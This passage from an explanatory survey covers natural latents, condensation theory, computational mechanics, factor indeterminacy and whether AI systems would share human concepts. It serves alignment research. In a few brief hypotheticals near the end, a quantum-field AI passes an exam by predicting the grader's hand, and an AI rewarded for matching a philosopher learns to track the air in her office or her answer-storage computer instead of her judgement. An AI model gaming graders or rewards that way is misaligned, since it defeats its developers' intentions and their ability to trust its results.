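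Their proof began by replacing the latent with a random redraw based on only one of the observables. It relied on an earlier result that this replacement could increase the errors by at most a small multiple. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours of working through the proof. With Lorell's help, they built counterexamples in which the error at that step grew without limit.

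The conjecture itself still looked true. For observables with two possible values each, Harwood and Gillen found that the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches with three values each gave similar results. They tried to prove a general bound using simple deterministic latents, such as a constant or a copy of one observable, but a commenter found a case where constants and copies both have large errors even though a perfect natural latent exists. In that case, two long strings have the same first half and unrelated second halves, and the shared half is the perfect latent.

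Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models. The proof shows that there is a fixed constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, and the proof works for that version too.

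The first value of C was 1771, compared with 9 in the flawed proof. Lorell and others have since lowered it to 698 and then to 96. C can't be less than about 1.95, because in some cases the best deterministic latent is that much worse.

The size of C matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1771 guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below about 18 bits, a bound that is useless for most concepts. A constant of 96 lowers the bound to just under 1 bit, and a constant of 2 would lower it to 0.02 bits.

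The theorem must let the three errors trade off against one another, because no constant works if we require the deterministic latent to leave no more correlation unexplained than the stochastic one does. The theorem also doesn't help when no good stochastic latent exists. But researchers who find one in data can expect a corresponding concept that both observations nearly determine. The guarantee between Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this theorem, because it already uses the deterministic definition.

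### When the two minds disagree slightly

The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A person and a machine will never agree that exactly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions don't always lead to nearly identical natural latents.

Suppose a cable carries a random message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so that the output matches the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and puts out random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. For Alice, the entire message is a natural latent between input and output. For Bob, the input and output are almost independent, so his natural latent is empty. Both latents have errors of only about a billionth of a bit.

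Alice's and Bob's natural latents differ by a million bits, even though their predictions are only about 50 bits apart as measured by KL divergence. About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either of them to the other's view.

It's debatable how much this should worry us. Alice and Bob disagree completely about whether the cable works, so we might expect them to have different concepts, and a single message would settle the disagreement. One commenter adds that people in this position usually keep two models, each with its own concepts, and weigh them against each other rather than blending them into one. On this view, KL divergence is a poor measure of how close two minds are, and another measure might give a usable theorem. A later addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a weaker guarantee using KL divergence. It covers latents that both minds build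 the same way, by redrawing each observable at random given the others. If the two minds' predictions are close, these latents approximately match, though the bound gets looser as the number of observables grows. The cable example shows that the guarantee does not extend to every natural latent.

The theorems therefore guarantee little about a machine in the areas where it predicts much better than we do. They apply best where human predictions are already about as good as any could be, as with a gas at equilibrium.

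### Who decides what the observables are?

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Suppose two beads slide along a wire and are always both near the left end or both near the right end. Let X₁ and X₂ be their positions. Either position reveals which end the beads are at, so "left or right" is a natural latent.

But we could just as well describe the beads by their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint shows which end they are at, so this description captures the same facts without the redundancy. Physicists routinely use both kinds of description, so critics of the theory object that its natural concepts depend on an arbitrary choice of variables.

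Wentworth replied that the choice isn't arbitrary, because physical influences are local. Each patch of space and time mostly affects its neighbours, and an agent's senses don't normally mix data from distant patches. We can describe each patch in many ways without changing what information it shares with the others.

The critics objected that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable, even though it combines particles that may be far apart. They also pointed out that many small, local changes of description can add up to one that mixes variables across a whole system.

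Wentworth's reply is plausible for animals and robots, whose eyes and microphones sample one place at a time. It is weaker for a system that learns from data somebody else has processed, such as a table of national averages. Such a system could start by dividing the world differently than we do, and the theorems would then not guarantee that its concepts match ours.

### Having the information without the concept

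The theorems also require Bob's latent to mediate. This assumes little about how he thinks, because any sufficiently good predictor meets the requirement. Suppose Bob looks at the first ticket and predicts the second, and let S be his entire internal state between looking and predicting. If his predictions are as good as the first ticket allows, then S contains everything about X₁ that is relevant to X₂. The tickets are therefore independent given S, so S is a mediator, and the colour is a function of S.

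However, S could be a photograph of the first ticket. The colour is recoverable from the photograph, but nothing in it corresponds to "colour" as a separate concept. The theorem guarantees that Bob's state contains the information, but Bob may never have singled it out.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect Bob would. If he has to pass what he knows through a narrow channel, he will want the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent. And if he wants conclusions that don't depend on any one input, he will want variables he can read off several inputs. They present both as intuitive expectations, not theorems, and each depends on the pressures he is under.

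Even a mind that kept only the natural latent might store it in a form that nobody else could use, because entropy doesn't measure how hard a calculation is. If Bob scrambled his photograph with a function that is infeasible to reverse, the result would still mediate between the tickets and Alice's guarantee would still hold, but she might never find out the colour.

When critics raised this problem about the earlier results, Wentworth agreed that those results didn't address encoding and said that it had become his main focus. The 2025 theorems have the same gap because they still measure everything in entropy. They also don't restrict how Bob predicts one ticket from the other, or what he does with the prediction. Where a natural latent exists and their other assumptions hold, the theorems establish that two minds have some of the same information, but not that they store it in the same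 format or reason about it with the same algorithm.

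## Other conditions under which the data fix the concepts

A natural latent is a single concept that connects a set of observations. People's concepts overlap and form hierarchies, so a fuller theory needs conditions under which two minds must share a whole system of concepts. Statisticians call a hidden structure identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate, up to a specified kind of relabelling. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives conditions under which a system of concepts is nearly identifiable. Among older fields, computational mechanics provides a clear example of identifiability, and factor analysis provides a clear example of its failure.

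### Filing concepts by what they are about

In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors bring questions from a known list, and the clerk answers them from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has at least one matching tag. The only measure of how well the notebooks are organized is how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better. A notebook on differential equations should have the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the clerk fetches the shared mathematics only once for a visitor who asks about both.

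In the theory, the questions are variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent has a scope, the set of variables it bears on, and the latents that bear on a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The cost of asking about a set of variables B is

cost(B) = Σ H(latent with scope A | all latents whose scopes strictly contain A),

summed over every scope A that overlaps B. The entropies are conditional because anyone who fetches a narrow notebook also fetches the wider ones that cover the same questions, so the narrow one need not repeat them. The cost can never be less than the entropy of the answers, H(X_B). A perfect condensation achieves this minimum for every possible B.

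Kirchner works through a small example in *elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three more tosses pick three words from that topic, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Any two of the words together contain 3 bits of information, and all three contain 4.

| Scope of the topic | Cost of asking about words 1 and 2 | Cost of asking about all three |
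|---|---|---|
| None (each word stored whole) | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| All three words | 3 bits | 4 bits |

Only the last arrangement is perfect. The others make the clerk fetch the topic more than once.

### When two filing systems must agree

A condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. First, each variable in a latent's scope must determine the latent on its own, as each word determines the topic. Second, given the latents with strictly wider scopes, a latent must be independent of everything except the narrower latents beneath it.

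Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same variables. By the agreement theorem, Alice's latents with a given scope or a wider one determine Bob's latents with that scope or a wider one, and vice versa.

The proof can reuse the result that a mediator determines anything redundant. Alice can read her topic from word 1, so the topic is a function of Bob's latents that bear on word 1, since those are enough to reconstruct the word. It is also a function of his latents that bear on word 2. These two sets of latents are independent given the latents they share, so by the earlier result the shared latents determine the topic. Repeating the step with word 3 shows that the topic is a function of only the latents that bear on all three words.

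The theorem matches collections of latents, not individual ones. Suppose Alice and Bob both file the topic correctly, then record whether each word comes first or second on their list for that topic. Alice lists the tools as "hammer, saw" and Bob lists them as "saw, hammer", but they list the animals in the same order. Their position records for a word agree if the topic is animals and disagree if it is tools, so neither record determines the other without the topic, even though both systems are perfect.

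A natural latent is the special case with only one shared concept. Its scope is all the observables, each observable is stored at its own scope, and every other scope is empty. The number of bits needed to ask about B is then the entropy of the latent plus the entropy of each observable in B given the latent. Mediation makes this equal to the joint entropy of the latent and X_B, and redundancy reduces that to H(X_B). No scope is wider than the natural latent's, so the agreement theorem matches individual latents here, and any two natural latents are isomorphic.

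Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose two switches control a hallway lamp, which is on whenever the switches are in different positions. If each switch is up or down at random, any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. In a perfect condensation, a latent that bears on two variables must be readable from each, but independent variables share no information. Each variable therefore has to be stored separately, which takes 3 bits, although the three together contain only 2 bits of information. Demski notes that for some data even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

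### Three models of the same points

Suppose a program scatters 36 points on a page in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, and all four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Three models could give the same probability to every arrangement of points.

The first model is sequential. It generates each point from all the earlier ones plus fresh noise, so a question about the first point requires only that point's noise, while a question about the last requires all 36 pieces. The second model is a neural network that turns one long list of random numbers into all the points at once. Even a question about a single point requires the whole list, so this model is efficient only for questions about the whole picture.

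The third model is hierarchical. It has latents for the shape, the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster, and each point's offset from its cluster's centre. Answering a question about one point requires only four of these latents: the shape, the centre of the point's group, the centre of its cluster, and its offset. In *condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls this property "local relevance".

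The hierarchical model is still slightly imperfect, because a single point does not determine the exact centre of its cluster. On any question, the model falls short of perfect by the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains after seeing the points the question involves.

When the scores are only nearly perfect, each step of the proof adds a small error, so the guarantee weakens for concepts that bear on many variables. Stopping after a few steps keeps the error small, but then the collection of Bob's latents that nearly determines Alice's concept is somewhat larger than the one that matches it exactly. Some of the information may lie in neighbouring concepts.

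In 2026 work, Eisenstat looks for weaker conditions that still produce agreement. In an "almost perfect condensation", any large enough number of the observations in a concept's scope must nearly reveal the concept, though no single observation has to. For example, each observation might be the sum of a roll of two dice from a collection of biased dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but many sums involving the same die reveal its bias. If the scopes of different concepts also differ by enough observations, Eisenstat expects the concepts of two minds to match one to one.

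Without that separation, each of one mind's concepts should still follow from a small group of the other's. Suppose a walker takes 10,000 steps, each one pace left or right at random. Alice records the walker's position at steps 100, 200 and so on, and Bob records it at steps 50, 150 and so on. Without Alice's records, Bob's entry for step 5,050 is uncertain by about 71 paces. Her entries for steps 5,000 and 5,100 reduce this to about 5. Neither set of records is more correct than the other, and Eisenstat leaves open whether a stronger kind of agreement is possible in such cases.

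The theory has had little testing on real systems. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, including GPT-2 small. One was a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are each rarely active. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, it got 86% of the way to the best possible score. When the concept was which of 50 words had come first, it did worse than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Four coarse divisions of the 50 words carry more information than four detectors for single words. Kirchner had not yet tested the theorem's central claim, that two sets of features that both score well agree with each other.

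### The smallest memory that predicts perfectly

Computational mechanics, a theory James Crutchfield and others developed in physics, concerns how little of the past a mind can remember and still predict the future as well as possible. Two histories count as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The resulting classes of histories are called causal states.

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always prints a 1, and after a 1 it prints either symbol with even odds. This is called the golden mean process. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states, "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1". The first occurs a third of the time, so recording the current state takes 0.92 bits on average.

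Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for the future. They proved that causal states predict as well as the entire past, that no equally good predictor has a smaller memory, and that any equally good predictor with the same size of memory is the same up to relabelling. A predictor that treated histories from different causal states as the same would get the probabilities wrong for at least one of them. Each memory state of an equally good predictor must therefore lie inside a single causal state, so the predictor's memory determines the causal state.

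The same argument covers predictors that store slightly more than they need. If a perfect predictor's memory has δ bits more entropy than the causal state, it contains exactly δ bits that the causal state does not determine. When δ is small, this leaves little room for an unfamiliar concept. For example, a predictor that remembers the last two symbols of the golden mean process uses 1.58 bits, which is 0.67 more than the causal state.

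However, the theorem assumes that the predictor is as good as possible for futures of every length, which is a demanding premise. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a mind interested only in the next few symbols could merge some causal states and still predict those symbols equally well.

A causal state always mediates between the past and the future, but it may not be a natural latent. In the even process, 1s come only in runs of even length, so a predictor has to remember whether the current run has had an odd or even number of 1s so far. Counting back to the last 0 or forward to the next 0 gives the answer. The past and the future therefore both reveal the causal state, which makes it an exact natural latent. In the golden mean process, a 1 is equally likely to have followed a 0 or a 1, so the future often doesn't reveal the causal state. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of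 Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls such a process "cryptic". It has a unique minimal predictor even though its causal state fails the redundancy condition.

### Generating is different from predicting

Uniqueness can disappear if a system only has to generate a process and not predict it. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares a fox that tries to predict a mouse's path with the mouse that generates it.

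In one process of 0s and 1s, each symbol differs from the last with probability 3/4. The smallest perfect predictor stores the last symbol, which takes 1 bit. Ruebeck and colleagues found two smaller generators, each needing 0.92 bits. One has a state that always prints 1 and a mixed state that prints 0 with probability 3/4. After printing a 1, it always enters the mixed state. After printing a 0, it enters the "always 1" state with probability 2/3 and the mixed state otherwise. The chance of a 1 after a 0 is then 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, as required.

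The other generator is the same except that 0 and 1 are swapped. The two generators are equally small and produce the same process, but neither one's state determines the other's.

Generators can be smaller than predictors because they make some of their random choices early. Their state then contains information about the next symbol that no observer could work out from the past. The difference is largest when the process is almost random. If each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.51, a perfect predictor still needs 1 bit, but a generator needs only about 0.14 bits.

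### Factor analysis and what it leaves open

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. Charles Spearman used it to try to measure general intelligence from school test scores.

Suppose one researcher explains a set of scores by verbal ability, v, and mathematical ability, m, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Another uses overall ability, (v + m)/√2, and verbal leaning, (v − m)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so the second model fits any set of scores exactly as well as the first. Any other rotation of the two factors would too. Each researcher's pair of factors can be calculated from the other's, but no single factor in one pair determines a single factor in the other. The same problem arose earlier with blends of a gear's speed and temperature.

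Researchers can rule out rotations by adding restrictions, such as requiring certain tests to depend on only one factor. But Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, shows that this does not fully determine the factors. A handful of tests can't determine both the common factors and the separate influences on each test, because there are more unknowns than scores. Adding random noise of the right size to the best estimate of a factor from the scores produces a new factor that fits the model perfectly, and different noise produces a different factor.

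If the best estimate has a correlation of ρ with the factor, two factors built this way can have a correlation as low as 2ρ² − 1. Suppose three tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with general intelligence and have nothing else in common. Then ρ is 0.71, and two researchers could have measures of "general intelligence" that fit the data perfectly but are uncorrelated with each other. With 30 such tests the lowest possible correlation is 0.82, and with 300 it is 0.98. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of measurements grows without limit.

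The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that this is just ordinary uncertainty about a person's score, and that statisticians can report it as such. Peeters replies that describing the uncertainty doesn't remove it. When we compare two minds, the noise is like the coin toss that Alice could attach to the colour of her tickets. Excluding it leaves the best estimate of the factor, which Alice and Bob can both calculate from the scores. With three tests, though, this estimate accounts for only half of the factor's variation.

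### Which minds face these demands?

In all of these theories, good prediction fixes the concepts only if some further condition is met. Redundancy is mainly a condition on the evidence. A mind that observes the same thing in hundreds of ways has little freedom in what it infers, whatever its design, so a system with more sensors and more data than we have should find more concepts that the evidence determines.

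Minimal memory is a constraint on the mind, and animals plausibly face it because brains use a lot of energy. A language model that can look back at all the text in its context window has much less need to compress that text into the smallest possible state. It may compute the causal state to predict well, but it can keep much other information too.

A mind that can attend to only a few things at once plausibly needs easy retrieval, but Demski doubts that condensation models this well. The model doesn't count the time the clerk spends thinking, and its rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. If the clerk could use a clever index instead, retrieval would be easiest with the answer to each question written out separately, with no shared concepts. If only storage space mattered, the best method would be to compress everything into one unreadable block. Demski suggests that useful abstractions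 may come from a trade-off between ease of retrieval and storage space, which the present theorems don't cover.

The agreement theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob start with the same list of variables. Demski interprets these variables as questions that interest the person asking them. Under that interpretation, two minds with different interests could each organize their answers perfectly and still form different concepts.

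## The view that concepts depend on the observer

People share some concepts more fully than others. *Convergence of abstractions* lists "cat" and "pain" as concepts that humans tend to share, but notes that people disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a situation. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis think that where people do agree, it is mostly because they are alike, rather than because of the world itself. Humans have similar eyes and brains, live on the same planet and want many of the same things.

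### Changing one thing at a time

Alfred Harwood argues for this view in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) by imagining pairs of systems that differ in a single respect. In one pair, two AI systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The first may form a concept of blue, and the second won't. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to reply that this doesn't count, because the cameras differ. They could say the same about systems with different surroundings, memory limits or goals. But with enough of these exceptions, the hypothesis would mean only that identical minds have identical concepts.

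One reader answered that a general intelligence can get around the limits of its senses. Some deafblind people have learned to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma. Similarly, the black-and-white system could tell blue things from red ones by looking through blue glass, which leaves blue things bright and makes red things dark. But it would need a reason to try this, and that depends on its goals.

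To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a board of 36 squares in six rows of six, each black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square under it. At the end, the player gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The player could memorize what to do on each square, which takes 72 rules. If training penalizes long programs, the player will more likely learn four rules that use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An otherwise identical player that scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle would learn "rim" and "middle" instead.

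Wentworth argues that only general, capable agents need nearly all the natural abstractions. This explains why a narrow player might lack a concept, but not where "rim" came from. The squares are random, so they carry no information about each other, and the board has only a trivial natural latent. The scoring rule supplies all the structure. There are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, ways to divide the board into two parts, and each is the right one for some scoring rule. If every rule were equally likely, even the useful hypothesis would fail on this board, because no short list of concepts would serve most players.

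Harwood's game shows that goals can create concepts as well as choose among existing ones. But the real world is not much like the game's board. You can infer a lot about the rest of a gas or a forest from one part of it, and the game doesn't show that a mind with unusual goals could achieve them while ignoring this.

Another reader suggested putting both players on the same board, where they want the same colour on 18 squares and opposite colours on the other 18. If the first player thinks only in halves, it can't tell which of its squares the second will flip back, because 10 of them are in the top half and 8 are in the bottom. Once it learns "rim" and "middle", it can predict every one. Harwood had argued that humans understand the honeybee's dance, which tells other bees where to find nectar, only because some people valued understanding it and studied it for years. But the shared board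 shows that a player can need another's concepts just to protect its own score. An AI system that has to deal with people would have the same kind of reason to learn human concepts.

Harwood also reports a suggestion from Alex Altair that might save a version of the hypothesis. Perhaps a small change in goals changes a mind's concepts only slightly, and only a very strange goal produces very strange concepts. For example, if the scoring rule changed for one square, "top half" would still give the right answer for the other 35. Harwood had not found any work that made this idea precise.

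### One molecule in a gas

Martín Soto raised the problem of goals with Wentworth, using the hypothesis's best example, a gas. Pressure is useful to people who care about large-scale events, such as a tank bursting. But someone who cares only about the position of one particular molecule can't use the pressure to guess whether it is in the left or right half of the tank.

Wentworth replied that no other concept would help someone with this unusual goal either. The collisions are chaotic, so after a short time nobody can do better than even odds.

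Soto then pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that this answer depends on what the observer can measure. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize nearly everything that our observations reveal about the gas's future. An observer with different senses would make different observations and might need a different summary.

They also agreed that the dependence might weaken because a general agent often doesn't know in advance what it will need, like a player who finds out how to win a game only near the end. The agent therefore benefits from learning widely and building instruments, such as thermal cameras, that extend its senses. Two agents who keep doing this should end up able to track much the same things. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments, and none came up in the conversation.

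A commenter doubted that any general mind can learn any natural concept when it needs to. This looks easy in the gas example because only one level of summary lies between the molecules and the whole box. But most concepts depend on others. Nobody can understand a covalent bond without first understanding atoms and electrons, and a mind with limited time may never learn a concept that depends on a long enough chain of others.

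Soto's argument refutes the unique hypothesis if "unique" means that the right concepts are the same for every observer, whatever it can sense. The useful hypothesis could still be true, because a mind with better instruments than ours could still have our concepts among its own.

### Is temperature in the gas or in the observer?

In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram describes an observer as something that reduces the world's complexity to a representation that fits in a finite mind. For example, when countless molecules strike a piston, the observer extracts only the pressure. Physicists call this kind of reduction coarse-graining. If the observer does the reducing, other observers might do it differently, and some critics argue that even temperature depends on the choice of coarse-graining.

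One choice is the scale of observation. A cube of air 16 nanometres across holds about 100 molecules, and their average energy fluctuates by about 8%, which corresponds to 24 degrees at room temperature, so temperature is of little use to an observer that small. It would also be of little use to a mind that acted faster than molecules collide, because each molecule moves in a straight line between collisions.

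Defining entropy in physics involves another choice, because entropy counts the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells, but nothing in classical physics determines how big a cell should be.

The size of the cells does not affect temperature. Making every cell smaller adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of a given gas, and temperature depends only on how the entropy changes as the gas gains energy. The differences an observer can detect matter more. Suppose someone removes a partition between equal amounts of two neon isotopes at the same temperature and pressure. An observer who can't tell the isotopes apart sees nothing happen, while one who can sees them mix and calculates that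 the entropy has risen by one bit per atom. Both observers read the same temperature off a thermometer, so entropy depends on the observer in a way that temperature does not.

Critics also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In an ordinary gas it measures the average energy of the molecules' motion, but light can also have a temperature, and it contains no molecules. This is a problem only if a natural concept must match one kind of microscopic thing. Two objects are at the same temperature when no net heat flows between them, whatever they are made of, and that fact is useful to anyone who handles hot objects.

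In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth gives a reason why observers have little choice about which information to keep. If a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 at random to every possible string of a million bits, someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the bits still knows almost nothing about the output. The missing bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible strings, about half of which give a 1, so the best guess beats a coin toss by only about one part in a hundred million. Almost all rules behave this way, but a majority vote is an exception. With 50 of a million random bits missing, its result could still be predicted correctly about 99.8% of the time.

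Predicting a gas from its initial state is like applying the random rule, because after enough collisions the answer depends on details of that state too small for even a superintelligence to measure. Conserved quantities, such as the total energy, are among the few that remain predictable. This is a good answer for any observer slow and large enough for the collisions to matter, which includes every human and probably any machine that people would want to understand.

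Physics as a whole gives critics a better case than temperature does. Its theories work at different scales and don't always join smoothly. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in lines, predicts infinite brightness along the curves of light at the bottom of a swimming pool. Wave optics predicts finite brightness with fine fringes. Physicists keep both theories because each is convenient for different problems. That counts against a single right set of concepts for light, but the useful hypothesis would lead us to expect it.

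### Concepts about one's own mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the opposing view most bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from our concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to this claim. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about it. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe is reasonable, because people could not reliably express what they want in terms the AI uses.

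Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than the list. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expects some overlap where the aim is purely to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in concepts that depend on the AI's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", which doesn't describe a property of the environment. An AI might have nothing like human effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He added that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. He also said that he and Wentworth probably disagree more about whether training can reliably give an AI any intended goal.

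The example of Ana and Chloe shows how this could happen. Ana stored a number in binary, and Chloe stored the same number as its prime factors. They know the same facts about the box, but would disagree about whether adding 1 or factoring is the easy task.

The comments on Wentworth's post list "appealing" as another concept that depends on the observer, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that do not. Marriage depends on people, but an outsider could learn what it is by watching them. A comment on *The Plan* suggests that love, humour and probably consciousness also depend on the observer, because they may be natural only to a mind built like ours.

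A commenter objected that one can always restate an observer-dependent concept as facts about the speaker. Someone who met intelligent aliens could learn to predict what they find easy without finding the same things easy. A machine studying humans should be able to do the same, and it would have a practical reason to, since people act on their feelings and values. But it would then know "easy for humans" as a fact about humans, much as a zoologist knows what a bee's dance means, and might not use the concept when thinking about anything else.

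Yudkowsky's later position is therefore largely compatible with the useful hypothesis for physics and much of everyday life, but it rules out the unique hypothesis for concepts such as ease and humour, on which many human values depend.

### Powerful minds that agree with each other

Several commenters on Wentworth's post do not dispute that capable minds converge on the same concepts, but doubt that humans have those concepts. One expects very powerful AI systems to model the world in ways that are similar to each other but different from ours. This commenter reasons that human concepts allow a certain level of error, and that a mind that wants far less error will have to replace them.

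The commenter compares us to a four-year-old who divides people into good and evil. When the government does something bad, the child concludes that it contains evil people and that good people should replace them. An adult can fully understand this reasoning and still think it has almost nothing to do with how governments work. A powerful AI might likewise see our concepts as an accurate account of how humans think but a poor account of the world.

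On this view, there is a single best set of concepts, but it is not the one we use. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems limit how much the two sets can differ, because the natural latents of a theory that already predicted well carry over to its successor. Temperature and "tree" are therefore good candidates to survive, since people already predict gases and trees well. The theorems don't support the same conclusion about the child's concept of "evil people", or about adult concepts in subjects where we predict poorly, as we often do in the social sciences.

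### A mind that thinks in quantum fields

Wentworth gives an extreme example of a capable mind without our concepts. In it, an AI models everything directly as quantum fields, the basic ingredients of matter and light in modern physics. Its model contains people, in that some regions of the fields behave exactly as people do, but the AI never reasons about people as such.

One commenter thought the system would have to understand human concepts to hold a conversation. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, replied that it could do so without any concept of a person, by calculating what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker might make and choosing the sound with the best result. In the same way, it could pass an exam by predicting how the grader's hand would move.

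No physical machine could do this literally. An exact description of 300 particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But even with unlimited computing power, the AI would face the problem of the random rule. It can't measure every particle in a woman named Maria, so it has to consider a vast range of microscopic states that fit its observations. The unmeasured details are mostly useless for predicting whether she will answer the phone. The useful facts are those that hold across nearly all of those states, such as that she is awake and recognizes the number. The AI's predictions would therefore depend on facts about Maria as a person, even if it never combined them into a concept. Bob was in a similar position when he kept a photograph of the ticket and never thought about colour.

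The missing concept would matter when somebody wanted to instruct the AI. Suppose its developers reward it for matching a wise philosopher's judgements, hoping that it will learn to do what she would approve of. It might learn to predict her beliefs, but it might equally learn to predict the vibrations of the air in her office, or the contents of the computer that stores her answers. All three give the same results while she is there, but once she leaves, the vibrations no longer reflect her judgements. Another commenter replied that a system trained on so much human writing would get constant practice at extracting people's opinions from its model. That practice makes it more likely, but not certain, that the AI would learn to predict her beliefs.

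So this mind could predict people without the concept of a person, but it would need something close to that concept to be loyal to someone. The example shows that a machine that talks fluently with people need not think about them as we do. It doesn't refute the useful hypothesis for real machines, because such a mind would require too much computation.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In a version with a modern date, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 will be blue.

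Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse, blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman and Quine both explained our preference for "green" by the history of the observer. Goodman concluded that we prefer it because we have a record of making predictions with it. Quine, in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, pointed instead to an inborn sense of which things are similar, which natural selection favoured because creatures that generalized badly tended to die.

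The theorems about natural latents don't settle whether concepts depend on the observer, because they compare only minds whose predictions agree. "Green" and "grue" carry the same information about everything examined before 2100, but they lead to different predictions about later emeralds.

Physics offers a better reason to prefer "green". A camera can respond to green light without knowing the date, but a grue detector needs a clock and a record of what people have already examined. Goodman could object that this description of the two devices is itself in our vocabulary, but the grue detector would still need more parts. There is a grue-like concept for every possible date, so Goodman's argument defeats both the unique and the useful hypothesis as claims about every conceivable mind. It is much weaker against physical minds with limited energy. They can still learn a grue-like concept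 when the wrong rule takes as few resources as the right one, as it might for a system that learns to predict the air in an office.

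## The view that many different goal-directed reasoning algorithms are possible

A machine could share all our concepts, preferring "green" to "grue" as we do, and still use them differently. In terms of the four levels, it would have the same information as us, perhaps even in the same format, but use a different algorithm. For a system with goals, the algorithm of most interest is the one that uses a model of the world to choose an action.

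### The parts of consequentialist reasoning

An article on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, lists four things that a consequentialist reasoner must do:

1. Predict the outcomes of different actions.
2. Rank those outcomes.
3. Search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high.
4. Carry out those actions.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* adds a test for whether a goal is about outcomes. Let A be a system's actions, S the later state of the world, and G whether the system succeeds. The goal is consequentialist if P(G|S, A) = P(G|S), meaning that once we know the later state, the actions give no further information about whether the system succeeded. In natural-latent terms, the later state mediates between the actions and success. "Cure this patient" passes the test, but "Never tell a lie"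 fails because success depends on the actions themselves.

The four parts specify a task but not how to do it. In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky held a series of written dialogues about this kind of reasoning. Ngo pointed out that someone writing a poem line by line may plan only a few words ahead, though the whole poem ends up highly polished. He asked whether this was a central example of planning. Yudkowsky replied that "planning is one way to succeed at search."

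### Choices that the four parts leave open

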